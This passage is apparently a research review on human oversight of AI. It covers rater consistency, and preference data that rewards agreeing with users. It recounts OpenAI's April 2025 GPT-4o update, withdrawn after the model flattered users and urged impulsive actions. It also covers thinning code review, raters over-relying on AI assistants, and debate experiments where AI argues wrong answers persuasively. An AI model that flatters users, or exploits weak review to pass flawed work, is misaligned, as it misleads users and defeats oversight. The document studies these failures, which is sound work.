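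Filtering could therefore introduce its own bias. People who regard anything that touches on a dangerous subject as harmful will score the whole theme high and look consistent, while people who make exceptions will have a lower average and look erratic. This could explain the 13-point gap just as well as leniency among careless raters could, and PluriHarms has no independent measure of harm that could decide between the two explanations.

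In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed 17 majority verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Dropping half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, but the simulation did not include a random half for comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how the counts of 17 and 11 relate to the 18.6%, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

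In a study of 97 raters, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test than the ratio, because it does not penalise a rater for noticing that two prompts differ. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add 500 labels, or $250, to a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each.

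A perfect score on repeated items shows only that a rater is consistent. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, whatever the developer meant by the word. AI assistance makes this limitation more serious, because a rater who accepts an assistant's every verdict, even when it is wrong, will also pass as long as the assistant gives the same verdict each time. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment, GPT-4's suggestions made workers' labels more alike, which suggests that assistance could raise agreement figures without improving judgement.

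### Agreement with the user in preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. No consistency check would catch a steady preference like this. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in the same work.

These two findings are consistent with each other, but neither shows that the raters' preference produced the assistants' behaviour. Answers that agree with users also tend to have other qualities that raters like. They are often correct, because users are often right, and they may be warmer in tone. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the qualities they have thought to measure. To show that the preference has an effect, researchers would have to change that preference and train a new model.

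Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's later analysis adds a condition for when such a preference would matter. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic depends on the covariance, in the model's original answers, between agreeing with the user and scoring highly. For a simple split between answers that agree and answers that do not, the ideal training formula from Halpern and colleagues gives this approximation when β is small:

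increase in agreeing answers ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × gap

Here p is the original share of agreeing answers, and the gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of the rest. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time and agreeing answers score 0.2 higher, which corresponds to 55 raters in 100 preferring them. With β at 5, the approximation predicts that the share of agreeing answers will rise by 21 percentage points. If all agreeing answers share one score and all the others share another, the exact increase is 24 points, from 30% to 54%.

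The gap includes the effect of everything the reward model has learned to reward. Raters may like agreement but still mark down agreeing answers because these contain more factual errors. If the overall gap is −0.2, the same training reduces agreement from 30% to 14%. A bias towards agreement in the data therefore need not make the model agree more if something else in the reward outweighs it.

### Fatigue and strain

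There is little measured evidence that raters' preference judgements get worse over a working session. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement among three students fell, but the decline may have had causes other than fatigue. Agreement also fell from batch to batch, not within one sitting, and the students were labelling tweets rather than choosing between two chatbot answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a broader hypothesis about lasting, systematic changes that working conditions cause in raters' attention or emotional state. They suggest that workers may move between moderating disturbing content and ranking chatbot answers for the same contractor, and carry the strain over. The ranking work may also expose workers to distressing material itself. The researchers acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much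 less about preference ranking.

Their paper sets out five predictions, the effect size that would count in a first audit, and a plan for a pilot study on publicly available models. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only developers hold. The proposed audit looks for a particular emotional style in models' answers. They say this measure has not yet been shown to be reliable, and they do not claim that any existing model has the problem.

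Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note that labels from raters who work under the same conditions may be correlated, and so carry less information than the same number of independent labels. With n labels and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the effective number of independent labels is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred labels carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

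A persistent shift is a systematic error and does more damage. In an invented example, fresh raters pick the correct answer 73% of the time and tired raters pick it 40% of the time, perhaps because they have started to accept a faulty assistant's suggestions. If each group supplies half the labels, the reward model trains on labels that are correct 56.5% of the time, and the gap between its scores for the two answers shrinks from 1, with fresh raters alone, to 0.26. To show that tired people rely more on an AI assistant, researchers would need records of how long people had worked and what the assistant suggested.

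### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

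The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because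 it can favour agreeable answers.

Here, one part of the reward outweighs a bias in another until the weights change. OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example uses invented numbers. The primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs data score them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher combined score if the thumbs data make up less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering answer does if they make up more. Users behave the same way in both cases, and a fairly small change by the developer determines whether the users' bias reaches the model.

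Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to the model too, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It weighed the users' positive response against the experts' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

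The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had also added thumbs ratings to training. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, a more agreeable model will look better in both training and the test. The expert testers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. This gave them a standard that did not depend on user approval.

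The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29, three days before the longer one. It attributes the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and a month later regret acting on it, but a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. On April 29, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, but on May 2 it described them as an additional signal in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before, but neither account explains the difference.

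The timing is fairly good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, since it appeared with the new version and OpenAI describes the restored one as more balanced. The evidence that thumbs ratings caused it is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback can separate such causes, but they don't involve real users.

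The case also differs from the assisted rating that scalable oversight would use, because ChatGPT's users were rating answers written for them, often on personal matters, and had no separate assistant to point out flaws. It does illustrate how a developer with several layers of testing can miss an error that users share. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good.

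### How review changes when AI writes most of the work

Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the code becomes part of the product. Software companies log who reviewed each change and whether the reviewer commented, so researchers can track over years how people judge AI output at work. These reviews are human oversight of AI work under real deadlines, though they do not necessarily train a model.

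He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

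The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
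| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because there were so many more pull requests, the total number that received a human comment probably rose. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and they approved most of the extra pull requests without comment.

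A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, and the logs do not record how long anyone spent reading. Human review also declined partly because the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. That part of the decline was not a result of how individual reviewers responded to their workload.

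He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the doubling goal, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision. If reviewers had trusted AI-written code more than other code, one would expect the opposite, so the thinner review looks more like an effect of volume than of automation bias. The comparison is correlational, though, because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and by the end the unlabelled ones were a small and possibly unusual minority.

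There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. But these measures capture only faults that somebody has noticed. They miss defects that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain, so they cannot give the false approval rate, the figure that matters most for oversight.

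The study's design is strong for estimating how AI changed developers' output but weak for estimating its effect on review, which is the question that matters here. People adopted the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each adopter's output with that of coworkers whose use had not changed. The review figures show only one trend at one company, and the researchers present them as descriptive. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools and pushed their use hard, so its reviewers may have been under more pressure than reviewers elsewhere.

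Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper, covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it.

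Human review was least common among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who show strong signs of automation. People reviewed under 30% of their pull requests by the end, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Their rate was already low before coding agents came into use, so simply comparing them with other developers would overstate the effect of AI. The fall within the group is more informative, although these contributors may have taken on different kinds of work over the same period.

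Code reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand a pull request or to guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Depending on the practice, 39 to 46% had AI draft review comments that a person then handled, and 13 to 23% let it produce comments on its own. When an AI comment appeared on a pull request they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether it was valid.

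Those are self-reports, and checking the comments an AI has made does not reveal the faults it has missed. A developer who lets AI choose where to look may never read the code that contains the error. The survey also found a correlation between AI review and difficulty with the volume of work, but interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they are overloaded. If so, comparing teams that use AI review with teams that do not would make the tools look worse than they are.

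The same problem of interpretation arises with AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, because many of them ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. A high approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading the requests or that nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose that 2 requests in 100 are harmful and a user refuses 2. The approval rate is 98% whether the user refused both harmful requests or refused two harmless ones and approved both harmful ones. But the false approval rate, the share of harmful requests that the user approved, is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to know which requests the user should have refused, for example by planting some harmful ones in a safe test environment.

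## Experiments in which an AI assistant helps the rater

In a controlled experiment the researchers know the correct answers in advance, so they can count the errors that raters miss. They can also include a group of raters who work without the AI assistant, which is needed to measure over-reliance.

An AI assistant can make raters more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose its help raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the AI is right 85% of the time on its own. A developer who cared only about accuracy would then use the AI's ratings instead. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that this is often the case when people and AI work together.

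### Sending the hardest sentences to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their experiments on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth. The raters being studied were workers from the online platform Prolific who had passed a general competence filter but had no special skill in fact-checking. All could search the web, and some also saw output from the assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts.

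The AI's own verdicts were right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round, 475 people working without help got 75.1% right individually, and a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence got 80.6% right. But on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote.

Using people's ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest adds about 30 correct labels and raises accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off to get the best result on these. A range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on using exactly 62%.

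### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

The researchers next tried to help people with the hard sentences, even though the assistant was less accurate than people on these. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 workers each, rated the sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output, with warnings that it might be misleading.

| What the rater saw | Accuracy on the 280 hard sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where the AI's verdict was wrong |
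|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| For comparison, the AI's verdict with no rater | 60.5% | 100% | 0% |

The 45% is calculated from the study's other averages. It means that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than chance, while people without help did better than chance on the same sentences. Compared with no help, the full explanation corrected about half of the mistakes raters would have made where the AI was right, and spoiled about a quarter of the answers they would have got right where it was wrong, so raters weren't simply copying the AI. The AI was wrong on so many of these sentences that the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

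Showing raters only the evidence raised their accuracy by eight points where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong. A likely reason is that an AI can find a good source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it might quote a page that dates a bridge's opening to 1932 and still rate a sentence that dates it to 1923 as accurate. Raters who see only the quotation have to compare the two dates themselves, but they can skip that step if they also see a confident explanation.

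Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is limited because they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was misleading. Evidence may have looked harmless partly because it was often sound even when the verdict was wrong. The assistant also had no reason to pick misleading quotations, whereas an AI trained to win a rater's approval might have one.

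The advantage of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. If the help had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group, so the chance of at least one such gap would be nearly one in five, if the comparisons are treated as independent. Evidence was also clearly better than debate and narrowly better than a verdict with a confidence figure, but it did not clearly outperform most of the other kinds of help.

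The evidence of over-reliance is strongest for the versions that combined reasoning with a verdict. A verdict with only a confidence figure also led to over-reliance, but the result was close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The result for a bare verdict just missed that cut-off, so the study does not establish that a bare verdict avoids over-reliance.

The versions with raw search results and with the short debate between opposite verdicts made no clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. Raters may have ignored them. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest version, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

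Low effort does not fully explain the over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters then did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67% instead of 61%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Every version of the AI's help also made raters slower, and raw search results slowed them most.

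The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same on other sentences, evidence would give the highest accuracy when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Between about 74% and 76%, reasoning and verdicts would be best. Above that, using the AI's verdict without a rater would be more accurate than either kind of help. These thresholds are rough, because sentences that are easier for the AI would also be easier for people, which would change the percentages. But they fit the study's finding that on sentences where the AI was more confident, some fuller kinds of help outperformed evidence but not the AI alone.

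### What happened when raters had practice

The experiment with ten groups produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the team repeated the evidence version with 264 people and let anyone from the earlier rounds take part. The raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. With the AI rating the rest, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%.

The 89.3% from unaided raters was measured in the first round, when they were new to the task, so the two-point gain over that figure combines the effects of evidence and experience.

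A later round gives a fairer comparison because all its groups came from the same experienced pool and worked over the same period. Unaided raters got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, up from 67.3%, which put them slightly ahead of the earlier group that had seen evidence. With majority votes and the same cut-off, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Both figures are below 91.3%, perhaps because this round collected fewer ratings per sentence, which made the majority vote weaker.

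Evidence probably stopped helping because practised raters could find and judge sources themselves. The fullest help, which included reasoning, verdicts and a confidence figure, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

That 70.0% is almost the same as the 69.8% that less practised raters had scored with a nearly identical version that left out the confidence figure. Practice seems to have improved people's unaided judgement but not their judgement after reading the AI's answer. If so, raters who keep improving while their assistant stays the same will eventually judge worse with it than without it. A developer who chooses a type of assistance by testing it on new raters cannot assume that it will still help them a few months later.

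Something other than practice could explain the better unaided scores. The rounds drew on one pool of raters but not on exactly the same people. The raters who return to a task may be the ones who are good at it, so the average could rise without anyone improving. Some raters had also practiced on fact-checking tasks for other teams, without this assistant.

Raters might also have remembered sentences or evidence from earlier rounds, which would make unaided raters look better than they were. This effect was probably small, because most people had rated only a few dozen of the 1,918 sentences. The study reports averages for each round, but researchers would have to compare the same people's early and late ratings to separate learning from selection.

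Majority votes also improved less than individual ratings did. An appendix to the study gives 84.7% for the first round and 85.8% for the later one, although the main text gives 80.6% for the first. By the appendix's figures, practice only slightly improved the group's combined judgement, which is what a developer would use.

### Questions that raters cannot answer alone

Most people who can use a search engine can fact-check a sentence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) instead chose questions that few people could answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They had reanalysed an earlier successful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and suspected that participants did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Each new question had two possible answers.

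In the first of the researchers' two experiments, which the published version calls preliminary, 192 Prolific workers each discussed four questions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, still below the model's own 75%.

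Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly, compared with about 82% on the questions the model had got right. The researchers read those 72 conversations to see how people had reached the correct answer. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer, so people only had to agree with it. In 40 others, people had noticed the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Looking for contradictions would fail with a model that defended a wrong answer consistently, as a more capable one might.

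Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference too small to rule out chance. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The arguments also made people's stated probabilities worse, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The score was 0.376 for people who read both arguments and 0.329 for people who read neither. Those without the arguments mostly agreed with the model and did so confidently, which scores well when the model is right three times out of four but would score badly with a less reliable model.

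### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

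The research questions did not help, as people who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve items that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. An AI that gets a problem wrong may also be bad at suggesting how to check its answer.

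Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the overall shift towards GPT-4 was smaller in those cases. One participant said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias.

A rater who looks for problems in an answer and finds none can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it, even if it is wrong. In an invented example, a rater is 75% sure that the AI's answer is right, then checks it. Raters find a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. If the rater finds none, as happens for 60% of wrong answers, confidence should rise to 83%. If the rater finds one, confidence should fall to 27%. Averaged over wrong answers, confidence should drop to about 60%.

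A rater who knows how often research reveals an error will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers after researching them. The participants became more confident, so they were probably making a real mistake, although the twelve wrong answers may have been unusually hard to refute. The participants may have preferred evidence that agreed with the AI, or they may have overestimated their own research and thought that 20 minutes of searching would reveal any error in surgery or contract law. These two causes call for different remedies, since hiding the AI's answer might fix the first but would not make anyone better at legal research.

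The first 67 people received a flat fee per question, and the remaining 39 could also earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions. The second group still became more confident in wrong answers. The research questions did slight harm in the first group and none in the second, but the instructions also changed between the two, so the bonus may not explain the difference.

A side group of ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without AI help. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Copying GPT-4 on every question would have given a score of 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored within a few points of that. Seeing the answers may have lowered the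 best searchers' scores and raised the worst searchers' scores, although ten people are too few to establish this.

Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The version published in March 2026 limits its conclusion to these simple methods, and its abstract adds that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

### Labels with no single right answer

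Confidence also rose in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, even though the task had no agreed answer. Among the 410 workers, those who saw a language model's suggestions moved towards its labels and felt more confident in their own. They also reported a better understanding of the community whose conversations they were labelling, and rated the suggestions as fairly helpful.

The suggestions did not make workers faster. On the New York conversations, workers spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Only the assisted groups had to answer a question about how useful the suggestions were, which may account for part of the extra time.

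The researchers included a few excerpts with an obvious label to check that people understood the task. Workers labeled these incorrectly about 12% of the time, with no clear difference between those who had suggestions and those who did not, so people seem to have kept reading the excerpts. The suggestions probably had most influence where several labels were defensible, and a check that uses only obvious cases would not detect that.

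An experiment like this cannot show whether people working with AI do better than the AI alone, because its answer key is the majority view of unaided workers. The concern for training is that a developer who wants people's views would partly be collecting the assistant's answers, from workers who have become more confident that the labels are their own.

### Critiques of code

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an earlier attempt to help raters find errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described it in 2024 in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a language model to write critiques of code, partly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether the model's critiques identified them.

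CriticGPT found more bugs than individual reviewers did. Jain and colleagues count this as a mixed result because people working with CriticGPT did not outperform CriticGPT alone. The human-AI teams found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did, but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A developer who worried only about missed bugs would therefore have had little reason to keep the human reviewer, but one who also worried about invented bugs would have had good reason to. A missed bug lets bad code receive a good rating, while an invented bug penalises good code. A model trained on invented bugs could learn to avoid good ways of writing a program.

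### Two more favourable results

The clearest success for reviewers with AI assistance comes from a study of court judgments. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can issue a default judgment against them after checking that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgments. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, and a further 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

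The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued before the legal deadline. For each one, it recommends a finding and highlights the passages or tables in the case file that support it. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where reviewers would otherwise have had to search through many documents, with errors falling by as much as 62% and time by as much as 34%.

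The law students saw recommendations as well as evidence, and two differences between the studies could explain why this result seems to conflict with the fact-checking study. First, the law students reviewed every requirement, while the fact-checkers' results come from sentences on which the AI was unsure. A recommendation helps more when the AI is usually right. Second, the legal task was easier to check, because all the relevant information was in a file of about 55 pages and the assistant pointed to the exact passage. A fact-checker who doubts a quotation from the web has to look for other sources and may not know when to stop.

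The students had more time than court attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. Worledge and colleagues consider their test conservative because hurried staff would miss more without help. But hurried staff would also have less time to open the highlighted passages and might accept wrong recommendations more often. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger in a real court.

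The other favourable result, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), concerns training data directly. The paper describes 40 million answer pairs with preference labels. People supplied a smaller set of carefully verified labels, which language models used to guide their labelling and filtering of the rest. The team trained eight reward models on 26 million of the pairs and reported the best results at the time on seven reward-model benchmarks.

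This is good evidence that people and AI can produce useful data by dividing the labelling, but weak evidence about how raters respond to help, because the benchmarks test only the finished reward models. Some benchmarks of this kind also treat human preferences as the correct answers, so an error that people share would not lower a model's score.

### When helped raters beat the AI

| Study | What the rater saw | Result against the AI alone |
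|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences | Search results and evidence | Better, 73.3% against 60.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences | Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better, 69.8% against 60.5%, but not clearly better than unaided people |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | Conversation with the model | Worse, 69% against 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | Conversation and an argument for each answer | No clear difference, 73% against 75% |
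| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | A written answer, with or without research questions | No gain, 73 to 74% against 75% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Suggested labels | No independent answer key |
| CriticGPT | Critiques of code | About as many bugs found, fewer invented |
| Worledge and colleagues | Recommendations with highlighted passages | Main result is a gain over unaided people |
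| Skywork-Reward-V2 | People verified some labels and AI extended them | Tests the reward models, not the raters |

In the two studies that compare accuracy directly, raters with AI help were clearly more accurate than the AI only on sentences that the researchers had selected because the AI had low confidence in its answers. Unaided people were already more accurate than the AI on those sentences. On the full set, raters with help were not more accurate than the AI, and combining raters with the AI gave better results only because the AI handled the sentences on which it had high confidence. This method requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because people never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

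The table cannot show which kind of help is best, because the studies also differ in task difficulty and rater skill. The fact-checking experiment is stronger evidence on this question, because separate groups from the same pool of raters rated the same sentences with different help.

The kind of error raters make can matter more for training than their average accuracy. On the hard sentences, unaided raters were wrong 33% of the time, and the AI also made a little under half of those errors. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were wrong 30% of the time, but the AI had made the same mistake in about 72% of those cases. With this help, most individual ratings of the sentences the AI misjudged agreed with its mistake, so for many of those sentences, adding raters would have made the wrong label more likely. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would see a small improvement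 and miss that the labels had become worse at correcting any model that makes the same mistakes as the assistant.

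## Experiments in which AI argues to a human judge

In consultancy and debate experiments, unlike most of those above, researchers tell the AI to persuade a human judge as convincingly as it can. They assign it an answer to defend, which may be wrong, and count how often the judge still picks the right one.

### How researchers run consultancy and debate

Most of these experiments use questions with two possible answers. In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. The judge questions the consultant for a few rounds and then chooses. In debate, two copies of an AI defend opposite answers over several rounds before the judge chooses.

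*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person evaluates one AI, and nobody else points out what the AI has left out. Ordinary training might produce convincing wrong answers only occasionally, but half of consultancy sessions are designed to produce them.

That even split is also the main difference from ordinary feedback. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right 50% of the time, but a rater who always agreed with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would be right just as often as the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues point out that the split gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study but leaves out the danger that people defer to an AI because they know it is usually right. They therefore used open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer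 it would have given anyway. They did not also train the AI on how convincing evaluators find it, which would have made for a harder version of the experiment.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In 2022 Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a sequel that found the same for two-turn debate. People wrote the arguments because AI models could not yet argue well enough. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues describe the debates as short and conducted without full access to the information.

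Michael and colleagues used the same collection but let the exchanges run longer. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The experts had read a science-fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, that the judge had not. They could show the judge short passages, which the software highlighted to mark them as genuine. The judge decided when to end the exchange.

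Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The researchers estimated that the highest accuracy achievable in practice was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate did not help. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated passages it had already shown.

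Judges also gave probabilities, which show that accuracy was only part of the problem. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies with people, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Confident mistakes can easily produce such a low score. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure averages −1.18 before the deduction for extra rounds, while an equally accurate judge who claims to be 74% sure averages −0.83.

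In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters clearly helped human judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo, again on QuALITY stories, with software that marked genuine quotations. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. In the test phase, these judges made 953 judgements and were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

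The judges' confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts and send the remaining questions to someone else.

### What happens as the consultant gets more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. They had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge in this part of the study was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person. It became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

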